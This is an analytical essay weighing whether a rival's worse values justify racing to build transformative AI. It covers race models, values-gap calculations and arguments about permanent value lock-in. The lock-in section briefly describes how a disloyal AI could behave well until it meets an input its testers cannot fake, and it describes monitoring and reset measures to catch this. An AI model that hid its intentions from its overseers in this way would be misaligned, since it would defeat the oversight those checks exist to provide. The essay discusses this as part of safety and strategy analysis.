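# Whether a rival's worse values justify racing to build transformative AI

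## The argument and its premises

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The industrial revolution changed measures of human well-being and power more than the Black Death or the world wars did. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that has used the term since 2016, found that most people who encountered this definition thought it meant a smaller change than the foundation intended, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk.

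People who expect transformative AI soon disagree about whether to hurry to build it. One common argument for hurrying is that whoever builds it first will determine what the long-run future looks like, and a rival would shape that future according to worse values than ours. On this view, getting there first is worth some danger. "Ours" may mean a company's values, but more often means a country's.

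In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) defends the idea that people who fear AI should at least consider slowing it down. She presents the argument for racing as a dialogue, based on the sort of conversation she had with friends who doubted that idea. She begins by saying that nobody has a reason to race if the prize is death for everyone. Her friends agree, but they do not think death is certain. They say racing is worth it if there is some hope of surviving, their own side's control would be a bit better, and the others are going to build powerful AI anyway. Grace asks whether they would still do better to work on safety, since that helps whoever finishes first. They answer that it helps only somewhat, because the rival may ignore the research, and add that the rival's values are probably worse "by your lights".

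Grace wonders whether foreign values are really worse than local ones if the rival succeeds in making its AI do what it wants. She suggests that any humans with vast intelligence at hand have a similar chance of making a glorious future. Her friends retreat to two weaker arguments. The first is that similar creatures may come to similar values in the end, but the rival may be more foolish and lock in a poorly thought-through version of what it wants now. The second is that every project may be that foolish, but their own side may still have the better half-considered values. They admit that racing may well kill everybody, and that survivors may well squander most of what the future could hold. But they argue that in the few happy worlds that remain, an enormous amount still depends on which side's values prevail.

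The friends began by claiming that the two sides differ in what they value, but they now claim that the sides differ in how hasty they are, or in how good their hasty opinions are. These claims need different evidence. A survey of moral opinion in two countries would give some evidence about the values each might lock in tomorrow, but very little about what either would want after a thousand years of thought. The last reply also makes a concession, because if both sides would squander most of the future, persuading either of them to think first is worth far more than choosing which one prevails.

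### Six premises

Grace's paper turned into a set of games and a spreadsheet. Before any calculation, though, one can write down what her friends have to assume:

1. Someone will build transformative AI soon, whatever one's own side does.
2. The first to build it can fix the long-run future.
3. The rival's victory would be worse than one's own by a large margin.
4. Racing makes one's own victory more likely.
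5. The added risk of disaster costs less than the gain from winning more often.
6. No agreement with the rival would do better.

Premise 1 forecasts that the technology is near and that the rival will build it even if one's own side holds back (the "anyway" in the dialogue). Grace doubts that technologies arrive regardless of what people choose. She lists several economically valuable technologies that societies have slowed out of caution, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. Many countries barely pursue human genetic modification, although it might make them more competitive and they never explicitly agreed to abstain. None of these technologies seemed likely to give its inventor control of the future, so they are weaker evidence about one that does. The United States and China are the obvious countries to examine for what the leading rivals are trying to build and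 how each responds to the other.

Premise 2 needs two further terms. A *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase, is a lead in technology and other means large enough for complete world domination. The lead required depends on circumstances. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Value lock-in* is a state in which one set of values keeps control of the future for a very long time and can no longer be changed. Writers use the phrase loosely. Grace uses it for the act of bringing about such a state with powerful technology. *What is lock-in?* collects several definitions. One counts any property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Another, by the physicist Jess Riedel, requires a single highest decision-maker whose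 values never change. The racing argument needs something close to Riedel's version, because a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could dominate the world for a century and then lose its grip or change its mind, without ever locking in its values.

Most of the disagreement in the dialogue is about premise 3, which raises several questions. How large must the difference in values be before it can justify a risk? Would humans with vast capability come to want similar things anyway? Might a winner on either side lock in values that it would reject after more thought (*foolish lock-in*)? How can a team tell that its own values are better when it judges by those same values? By saying "by your lights", the friends concede that the rival could make the same comparison and get the opposite answer.

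The premise also depends on what alignment means. An AI is *aligned* if it does what the people who control it intend, so an aligned AI controlled by cruel people will carry out their cruel aims efficiently. If the rival's AI is not aligned, the rival's values will not determine the outcome.

In premise 4, *racing* means giving up some safety to go faster than one otherwise would, in order to finish before a rival. People can race without good reason, and Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) compares those who do to chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Premise 4 can fail if the rival speeds up in response, and it can be true but trivial if one's own speed hardly changes the odds of finishing first. On the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander holds that worrying about AI safety has too small an effect on America's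 race with China to matter. If he is right, abandoning caution would add little to America's lead.

Premise 5 introduces *disaster*, the outcome in which nobody's AI is aligned and humans lose control of the future. The friends' appeal to the size of the stakes does not help them, because disaster would forfeit the same future that the winner would otherwise shape. If that future were a thousand times more valuable, both the gain and the loss would be a thousand times larger. The argument therefore depends on how much racing changes the chances of each outcome, and on how the difference in values compares with losing everything. There is very little agreement about the chances. Holden Karnofsky's *How to make the best of the most important century?*, published on Cold Takes, reports an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents gave less than a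 5% chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the goodness of the future, others gave more than 95%, and the rest were spread across the range between. Karnofsky observes that people who expect alignment to be easy tend to ask who will build the AI, while those who expect it to be very hard ask how carefully anyone will build it.

The friends never state premise 6, nor do they ask whether the two sides could agree to slow down or share the result. Grace complains in her later post that people give up on coordination because they presume the other players are immovably committed to winning. The premise raises the questions of what happens when both sides accept the racing argument and whether they could share what each fears losing.

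### Four theses about an American lead

Mateusz (2025) divides the argument differently in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a post written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis. His version concerns the United States and has four theses. He finds that people usually debate only the last and take the other three for granted.

| Thesis | What it claims | Premises it covers |
|---|---|---|
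| Theoretical | An AI that gives a present-day superpower a decisive strategic advantage is possible | Part of 2 (domination, but not lasting control) |
| Beneficial hegemony | It would be good for the US to be the first to have that advantage, other things being equal | 3, without the large margin |
| Practical | The US can build such an AI in present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment | Part of 1 (that the technology is near) and the same part of 2, now as a claim about the near term |
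| Race optimality | Trying to build it is the best bet for making American values dominate, even if rivals react | 4 and 6, and 5 only in part |

The four theses match the argument's premises only loosely in places. None of them requires the winner's values to last, and according to a footnote, the future in question is not necessarily a very long-term one. The thesis about beneficial hegemony is that an American advantage would be good, which is a weaker claim than that a Chinese one would be much worse. Someone could accept the thesis and still think the difference between the two outcomes is too small to justify taking risks.

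The race optimality thesis also measures success more narrowly than premise 5 does, by how well a strategy ensures that American values dominate. The best strategy by that measure could still be a bad bet for the future as a whole if it made disaster much more likely. But the thesis includes the rival's reaction, which the dialogue leaves out. Mateusz recalls that the American atomic bomb prompted the Soviet Union to build its own. He adds that the thesis compares racing with the other strategies open to the United States, so finishing ahead of China would not prove it, since an arms race can leave both sides worse off than before.

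Most of his doubts are about the practical thesis, because world domination takes much more than being stronger. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but it failed to get its way in any of those wars. His more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have violently resisted attempts at contact. The comparison is weak, as he half admits, because industrial countries gain little from contact and so have had little reason to pursue it. The wars are better evidence, but they show only that a decisive advantage would have to be larger than any lead the United States has had so far, not that one is impossible.

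If the practical thesis is false, AI could still be dangerous, since a system might be able to take over or wreck civilisation without being able to reorder the world reliably in one country's favour. Premise 2 would then fail while the disaster in premise 5 remained possible, so a country that raced would risk that disaster for a prize that did not exist.

### Two arguments often mixed with this one

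The argument for racing can rest on the rival's carelessness or on its values. Grace lists Alexander's reasons against slowing down, and the first combines both worries: if Americans hold back, other people's competence will decide whether the world is destroyed, and other people's values will decide what the future is like if it survives. The worries can arise separately, since a rival could have worse values but be just as likely as oneself to build an aligned AI, or share one's values but be reckless. The remedies also differ. Sharing safety research with a careless rival who means well makes everyone safer. With a rival who has bad values, one should withhold the research if that rival's aligned AI would be worse than disaster. If it would merely be worse than one's own, sharing still helps, provided that it does not also help the rival to finish first.

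A reader's comment on Grace's Trojan horse post sorts the outcomes of the race by who wins and by whether the winner's AI is aligned. If the AI is unaligned, everybody is at its mercy, whoever built it. The values argument therefore depends entirely on the difference between the two aligned outcomes. The reader concludes that a rational player must either play as hard as possible or find a way to stop the game. This doesn't follow, because the comment leaves out how likely each outcome is, and playing harder may make the unaligned outcomes more likely.

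The other argument is that the country that leads in AI will gain ordinary kinds of power, with a richer economy and a stronger army. It may, but many technologies have given someone an advantage without determining the future. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander gives the example of electricity. Edison got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and all developed countries have electricity today. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. He thinks that, outside the most extreme scenarios, a country two years behind in AI merely has slightly worse AI, and it can steal the technology and catch up.

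One commenter on the 2026 post *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* remarks that gradual economic, military and industrial advantage looks like even more reason to race. Such an advantage may be a reason to compete, though it lowers the stakes. A lead that a rival can close in ten years is worth money and effort, but it hardly seems worth a noticeable increase in the chance that humans lose control of the future.

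Alexander complains that people say alignment needs no special attention because AI is just another technology, but also say there is no time for alignment because the race is too important to lose. He thinks a race could be lost for good only if an AI improved itself past every competitor almost overnight. In that scenario, nobody would have time to correct the AI at one level before it reached the next. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a 2019 post listed by the EA Forum, argues that slower progress could also produce a decisive strategic advantage. But if Alexander is right, premise 5 is hardest to believe under the conditions that make premise 2 most plausible.

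## How large the difference in values must be

Someone who races accepts a higher chance of disaster in return for a lower chance that the rival's values shape the future. To compare the two, let disaster be worth 0 and one's own victory with an aligned AI be worth 1. The rival's victory with an aligned AI is then worth 1 − e, where e, the *values gap*, is the share of the value of one's own victory that is lost if the rival wins. If e is 0, it makes no difference who wins. If e is 0.3, the rival's future is 70% as good as one's own, and if e is 1, it is as bad as disaster.

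### The break-even gap

Let p be the chance of finishing before the rival, and d the chance of disaster, which for now is the same whoever wins. One's own aligned victory has probability (1 − d)p, and the rival's has probability (1 − d)(1 − p). Multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up gives the expected value:

(1 − d)(p + (1 − p)(1 − e)) = (1 − d)(1 − e(1 − p))

Suppose a side has a 50% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster if it is careful, and a 70% chance of winning and a 20% chance of disaster if it races.

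| | Disaster | Own aligned victory | Rival's aligned victory | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not racing | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 − 0.45e |
| Racing | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.80 − 0.24e |

Racing is better only if 0.21e is more than 0.10, so e must exceed about 0.48. This means the rival would have to achieve at most a little over half as much value as one's own side would. Racing raises the chance of finishing first by 20 percentage points, but it raises the chance of an aligned victory by only 11, because some of the extra wins end in disaster.

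In general, the break-even gap is the added chance of disaster divided by the fall in the chance of the rival's aligned victory (here 0.10 divided by 0.21). Small changes in the forecasts can change it a great deal. If racing raised the chance of disaster only from 10% to 12%, a gap of 0.11 would justify it. If racing raised the chance of disaster by the full ten points but raised the chance of winning only from 50% to 55%, the break-even gap would be 1.11, and racing would make sense only for someone who thought the rival's aligned AI worse than disaster. Two people who judge the rival's values the same way can therefore reach opposite conclusions about racing because their forecasts differ.

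A careless rival also lowers the break-even gap in values. Suppose the rival's AI has a 30% chance of causing disaster if the rival wins, while one's own AI still has a 10% chance without racing and a 20% chance with it. The break-even gap falls from 0.48 to about 0.21. If the rival's chance of causing disaster were 50%, racing would be worthwhile even with no difference in values. So a person who favours racing may attribute that view to the rival's bad values when it rests mostly on a low opinion of the rival's engineering.

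### Why the size of the stakes drops out

Grace's friends thought racing was worthwhile even if both sides would squander most of the future. If each side would squander 99% of it, either side's victory is worth a hundredth of what it was before, and disaster is still worth 0. The expected value is 0.01(0.80 − 0.24e) for racing and 0.01(0.90 − 0.45e) for not racing. The factor of 0.01 cancels, as any other shared factor would, so e must still exceed 0.48 for racing to be better.

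The friends could answer that squandering makes a large e more likely. If one's own side would achieve 2% of what is possible and the rival 1%, they differ by only one percentage point, but e is 0.5 and racing is just barely worthwhile. This is a better argument, but it depends on a ratio, so it needs some reason other than the size of the future to think that one side's half-considered values are twice as good as the other's.

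The prospect that the winners would squander the future can also count against racing. Disaster would presumably kill or dispossess the people now alive, while an aligned victory by either side might spare them. The less the winners would make of the future, the larger the share of the stakes these lives make up, and that share is the same whoever wins. Suppose these lives count for as much as everything else one's own side would do with the future. The two winners then differ in only half of what disaster would destroy, so the gap within that half must be twice as large, about 0.95, to justify racing.

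### When losing is worse than disaster

The definition allows e to exceed 1. A rival who would fill the future with deliberate cruelty might be worse than no human control at all, in which case 1 − e would be negative. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mentions teams that hate each other this much but leaves them out of its model.

If e is above 1, one would rather the rival's AI failed than worked. If e is above 1/(1 − p), which is 2 when the odds are even, the expected value of the race is negative. A higher chance of disaster is then an improvement, even if one's own AI is as likely to cause it as the rival's. Anyone who claims a gap that large should be ready to accept that, if they could not stop the race, they would sabotage everyone's alignment work, including their own. In the worked case, racing is already worthwhile with e well below 1, so its defenders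 don't need to claim such a large gap.

### Grace's three games

The calculation so far treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. Grace asks what each player should do in response to the other, using three games with made-up numbers. In the first, an ordinary arms race, a player loses 1 by building weapons, and a player who builds while the other does not takes everything the other has, worth 10. In the second, the suicide race, everyone loses 10 if anybody builds. In the third, the safety-or-suicide race, any building brings a 50% chance that everyone loses 10, and otherwise the rules of the arms race apply. The table gives the payoff to one player.

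| Game | Neither builds | Builds alone | Holds back while the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the arms race, each player does better by building, regardless of what the other does, though both would prefer that neither built. In the suicide race, holding back is always better. In the third game, each player does best by copying the other.

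The third game also makes a strong assumption about values, that a rival's victory is exactly as bad as disaster. A player loses 10 if the world ends and 10 if the rival takes everything, which is a values gap of 1 on the scale used above. If the loser instead loses L, holding back against a builder means losing 10 half the time and L the other half, for an expected payoff of −5 − L/2. Building in return still gives −6, so it is the better response only if L is greater than 2, which corresponds to a values gap above 0.6. If L is less than 2, holding back is better whatever the other player does.

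Under Grace's rules, two builders cancel each other out, so neither gains anything if they survive. That suits weapons better than a technology whose first owner controls the future. A 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, instead gives two builders an even chance of winning and treats the winner's AI as the only source of danger. A player whose rival is building should then always build too, if winning is any better than losing. This result depends on assuming that a second builder adds nothing to the chance of disaster, which makes the break-even gap 0. The post therefore assumes an answer to the question in premise 5.

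In the post's model, the condition is different if the rival is holding back. Building is then worthwhile only if the chance of success times the gain from winning exceeds the chance of disaster times the loss from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a player should build only if the chance of disaster is below 10%. If the loss and the gain are equal, the limit is 50%. The harm of losing to the rival does not affect this condition, because a rival who is not building cannot win.

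One commenter objects that the gain from winning might be larger than the loss from disaster, since disaster kills everyone alive but victory brings the resources of the whole reachable universe. The post measures gains and losses relative to a world in which nobody builds transformative AI, so the objection depends on what would happen in that world. If people who waited could still build the technology later and more safely, a disaster would make them lose those resources too.

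### A case that only looks like a race

Grace also made a spreadsheet in which each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities. Relative spending on capabilities sets the chance of winning, and each player's AI benefits from its own safety work plus a fraction of the other's. Her example is a world in which most people would feel they ought to race:

- An unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in something mediocre.
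- A mediocre lock-in is worth 5% of the best future, or −5% if it is a bad one. One's own side always picks the good kind, but the rival has a 5% chance of picking the bad.
- With an aligned AI, one's own side achieves the best future. The rival has a 5% chance of ending up with the bad mediocre one.
- The rival spends everything on capabilities and nothing on safety.
- One's own side wins half the time if it does the same, and never if it spends everything on safety.
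- Half of one's safety work carries over to the rival.

Grace's answer is to spend everything on safety and let the rival win. An aligned victory by the rival is worth 0.9475, so e is only about 0.05. Her list gives no value for the 86% of unaligned cases with neither doom nor lock-in. If those turn out as well as aligned ones, an unaligned victory is worth about 0.864 if one's own side wins and 0.818 if the rival does.

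If one's own side spends everything on safety, the rival wins with half the possible safety. If that means an even chance of alignment, the expected value is about 0.883. If one's own side races, each side wins half the time with no safety, and the expected value is about 0.841. Racing is worse because an unsafe victory for one's own side is worth less than a safe victory for the rival.

This result depends on the rival using the research. If less than about 18% of one's safety work reached the rival, full racing would be better than full safety. The result also depends on the rival having fairly good values. With the other numbers unchanged, full racing is better once e exceeds about 0.14, a much smaller gap than in the earlier case because an unaligned AI does so little harm here. (Both figures compare only full racing with full safety, and some mixture might be better than either.) Grace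 uses the example to argue that it is far from obvious whether to go faster or slower, and it supports that claim. It would not support a general claim that racing is worse, since many people who worry about a rival have a gap larger than 0.14 in mind.

### How the values gap creates danger

In all these cases, the chance of disaster is an assumption. In a real race, it depends on how much safety the competitors give up, which depends on how much they mind losing. Armstrong and colleagues model this relationship for any number of teams, n.

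Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every level equally likely. It chooses a level of safety s between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for total safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. The AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The payoffs are the same as above, 1 for one's own success, 0 for disaster and 1 − e for another team's success, except that Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". When μ is large, the winner depends mostly on capability and a team gains little by skimping on safety, but when μ is close to 0, the winner depends almost entirely on how much each team skimps.

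They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They do this for three states of knowledge.

If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, all n teams choose the same level of safety and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, because with probability s the team gets its own future instead of a rival's. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, no team cuts safety.

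If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), capped at 1 (full safety), where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. More capable teams take more care, and the most capable team always wins, so the danger comes from races in which even that team has low capability.

If everyone knows everything, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. The second team would have to cut its safety below s − Δ to overtake a leader with safety s. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team, so it gives up if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses exactly that level, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. This means the leader takes very few precautions when its margin is narrow and its rival is bitter.

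For two teams and μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. The risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew their own resources but had no idea how hard AI would be to build. Whether it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities or only their own depends on e and μ. More teams usually increase the risk. With five teams and e = 1, the risk in the first column rises from 50% to 80%. But extra teams reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because it is less likely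 that all of them are weak.

A large gap in values thus makes a given chance of disaster easier to justify, but it also leads the teams to raise that chance. Enmity (e) in this model is whatever the teams believe it to be, so a mistaken belief that the rival's values are terrible is as dangerous as a correct one. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

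### What later models change

Teams in the 2013 model choose once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, two states decide in each period whether to deploy a dangerous technology or wait until they understand it better. A more powerful version of the technology is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe keep e below 1, reasoning that leaders of rival states would probably rather see the other state dominate than have a nuclear war annihilate both.

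In this model, if two equally advanced states wait for one of them to master the technology, each has an even chance of losing, which lowers its expected payoff by e/2, where e is the enmity between them. Suppose a cautious deployment today has a 9% chance of winning outright and a 1% chance of disaster, and otherwise changes nothing. Compared with waiting, a win raises the state's payoff by e/2 and a disaster lowers it by 1 − e/2, so deploying is worthwhile only if e is above 0.2. Below that, both states wait and the race is perfectly safe. Higher enmity never reduces the danger in the model, while most other factors can raise or lower it.

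Enmity also determines who takes the risks. A state that is behind and only mildly hostile waits, so the danger rises if it catches up. A very hostile state that is behind but has a real chance of winning cuts corners on safety immediately, and the danger falls if it catches up because it can then achieve the same performance more safely. Safety research can also backfire. In an example with e at 0.3, states never deploy the riskiest version if its chance of causing disaster is above about 20%, but they deploy it at every stage if the chance is below about 17%. A modest safety improvement can therefore lead them to deploy a system they would otherwise have left unused. This calculation assumes that the states settle on the safest available equilibrium, so they may take more risk than it suggests.

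The claim that knowledge is dangerous has held up less well. In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, add luck, so that a small lead only somewhat improves a team's chance of winning. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are nearly decisive. When luck matters more, public knowledge is often safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less hard, and this outweighs the recklessness of states that learn they are close. The published version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), keeps both effects.

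Emery and her or his colleagues' draft also drops the assumption that only the winner's carelessness matters.

The danger grows when the losers' systems can also cause a disaster, partly because the losers tend to be the ones who cut corners and partly because each side leaves safety work to the other. Enmity between rivals does the most harm in these races and in races where a small lead is nearly enough to win.

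Economists have since modelled races between firms, replacing e with a commercial prize. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at a wide range of mental work. In their model, more competitors make the race faster and more dangerous, because each firm shifts resources towards speed. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, since each can then put more into both speed and safety.

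Above the critical level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that stays out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so, as Dziuda puts it, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Competition can also slow deployment. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that firms sometimes deploy too early to gain the advantage of being first, but sometimes wait to learn from their rivals' experience. Waiting for this reason requires that a firm can arrive late and still profit, which premise 2 rules out.

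In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate two causes of racing, the wish to win and the neglect of harm to others. He models three laboratories moving from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months if they race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 69 months under a common rule, with a chance of about 4%. Removing the contest for the prize first closes over nine tenths of that difference, but removing it second closes less, and the average over the two orders is 65%. The average drops to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead. Gan takes his main inputs from an illustrative scenario, so these percentages are not forecasts, but they suggest that the desire to win can account for a large part of the danger even when the same disaster would destroy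 every firm.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that this desire need not keep a race going. Each of their two firms keeps developing whatever the other does when the risk is low compared with the profits, but prefers to stop if the other stops when the risk is high. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race always ends at a bounded level of technology, provided the risk eventually outweighs the profit from going further. If each takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, both may continue until disaster.

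*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleakest conclusion. It describes a "suicide region" where competitors deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. For nations, it argues that even a slim chance of controlling the technology is better than the follower's certain doom. This treats losing to a rival as equivalent to disaster, which sets e to 1, so only the chance of one's own aligned victory matters. Suppose a reckless sprint raises the chance of finishing first from 50% to 90% and the chance of disaster from 10% to 45%. If e is 1, the sprint is worthwhile because the chance of an aligned victory rises from 45% to 49.5%. If e is 0.5, the sprint lowers the expected value from about 0.68 to 0.52, and e would have to exceed 0.89 for the sprint to be worthwhile.

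## Whether the winner's values would last

The calculations so far assume that whoever wins determines how good the whole future is. To do that, a winner has to gain control of the world and keep it under the same values for as long as the future lasts. Many conquerors have controlled large parts of the world, but none has permanently set the values of the people they ruled.

### From a lead to control

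The usual argument that a lead would bring control is that AI could speed up its own development. Once AI systems can do the work of the researchers who improve them, each generation can help build the next one faster, and a developer can run as many copies as its computers allow. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that under such growth even a small lead could soon become a decisive advantage.

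Suppose capability doubles in the first year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, until progress stops at a ceiling after ten doublings. The leader reaches the ceiling just before the end of the second year, with about a thousand times its original capability. A follower six months behind has only four times the original capability then, so the leader is 256 times as capable. If capability doubled every year instead, a six-month lead would make the leader only 1.4 times as capable. But the follower reaches the same ceiling six months later, so the leader's advantage lasts only if it uses those six months to stop the follower. RAND, an American research organisation, reserves the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead that becomes lasting, self-reinforcing dominance.

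Mateusz doubts that this feedback will arrive in time or that the leader could use it. He wrote in 2025 that nobody knew what conditions such growth required or where it would stop. He cites American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the opponents were far weaker than China. A defender of racing can reply that those wars had too few loyal soldiers and officials willing to stay for decades, and that aligned AI could supply any number of them. This reply is fair for a country with an overwhelming advantage, but it doesn't help one with a partial lead.

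Such a country might be able to win a war with terrible losses, or to negotiate better terms without being able to dictate them. Mateusz doubts that it would attack. The United States didn't bomb Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s. Sabotage by hacking looks easier, but Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, took years to prepare. Much of the work was gathering intelligence, which is harder to automate than writing code, and China would guard its AI programme closely. If neither side dares to strike, the result could resemble the Cold War, with proxy wars that might grow into a larger one.

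A country's restraint towards an opponent that can retaliate is weak evidence of what it would do if it could disarm that opponent without a fight. But if the United States couldn't turn a lead into world domination, China probably couldn't either, and losing the race would then do much less harm than advocates of racing assume.

### How control could become permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, give the fullest argument that control could last. They assume AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and an institution with unchallenged military and economic power. They claim that such an institution could pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, but they say little about how likely anyone is to do this.

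Past regimes fell because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technology changed people's values, or subjects and soldiers rebelled. Finnveden and colleagues argue that each of these causes could disappear. A world government has no foreign enemies, digital minds need not die, and AI soldiers that share the government's goals won't join a coup. Ending death would probably not be enough by itself. An analysis they cite by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

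The institution first needs an accurate record of its goals. A written record is a poor one because nobody can ask, for example, the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they never saw. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was an emulation (a digital copy of a human brain) or an AI that had spent a long time discussing hard cases with the founders. Digital storage can also correct errors by keeping several copies of each bit and using the majority value. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million, and with five copies about once in a hundred million. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them in many places, where no single earthquake could destroy them all.

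An AI's goals can change as it learns on the job, even if its original values are stored perfectly, so the institution can keep an untouched copy of the original mind and start it afresh whenever a hard question comes up. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court. The restarted mind has to be briefed, and the way the facts are presented could decide its answer. To prevent this, the institution can start many copies, give them the facts in different orders and let them argue. It can periodically reset systems that do routine work to a tested state. Systems that have to learn for years can work under supervisors who know less about the job and whose goals have had less opportunity to change.

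Existing AIs can test a successor in simulated crises and inspect its internal workings before it takes over. A disloyal system might still behave well until it saw something the testers could not fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the system more closely whenever such an input appears, and using tools that read its intentions directly. If some argument reliably changed the mind of every AI that heard it, the institution could ban the argument or even halt philosophy altogether, so values that would not withstand scrutiny could last indefinitely.

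All of this requires aligned AI, but the AI would be easier to align than the kind racing developers need. Human-level systems would be enough, and the institution could use slow, wasteful methods to align them because it would have no competitors.

It would also have to keep others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a power of similar strength or escaping to unoccupied parts of space. In the most extreme arrangement, one loyal AI would watch each person all the time. Finnveden and colleagues use estimates that imply that renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or nearly $90,000 a year for each person watched. That was far more than most people earned, but the price of computation had been falling by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

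Some things could still break the arrangement. Stronger aliens could end it, though a meeting is probably billions of years away, and usable energy will eventually run out. In a highly centralised world, a computer attack might do worldwide damage that it couldn't do in a divided one. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about AI alignment and value drift, because nobody can list every way a mind that keeps learning might change. They are especially confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating. They give at least a 20% chance that stability for trillions of years is possible, and think it more likely than not if aliens don't interfere.

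Some values are harder to preserve by these means. An institution that aims to stay in power, obey the people and leave their beliefs alone must give up one of these aims if the people come to want a different government. A tolerant winner might therefore lock in much less than an intolerant one. This slightly strengthens the case for racing, because a rival's victory could do permanent harm even if one's own side would leave the future open. But bad values could still take hold later in an open future. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists change except by approved routes, such as voting or moral reflection, though this would still require some of the same means.

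### From ten years to permanence

Rulers could build lasting control in stages. AI might bring so much upheaval in a single year that they would want unusual stability just to stay in power for their natural lifetimes. If they could hold power for 10 years, they might use that time to find ways to hold it for the next 20, and then for another 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

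Suppose the rulers have a 90% chance of surviving each period. If every period lasts 10 years, they will more likely than not be gone within 70 years. If instead each period is twice as long as the last, they have a 35% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 12% chance of lasting 10 million. If the risk of failure also halves with each period, they have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. A modest advantage can therefore become permanent if holding power keeps making it easier to hold, though in most past regimes it eventually stopped doing so.

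### Values, institutions and rulers

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares the present to molten glass, which can take many shapes before it sets. One of his cases is ancient China. Happier World's *What is value lock-in*, a video based on the book, describes the many competing philosophies of the Warring States era, known as the Hundred Schools of Thought. Confucianism was relatively obscure until it gained influence under the Han dynasty, and it kept that influence for over a thousand years, according to *Short summary of What We Owe the Future*.

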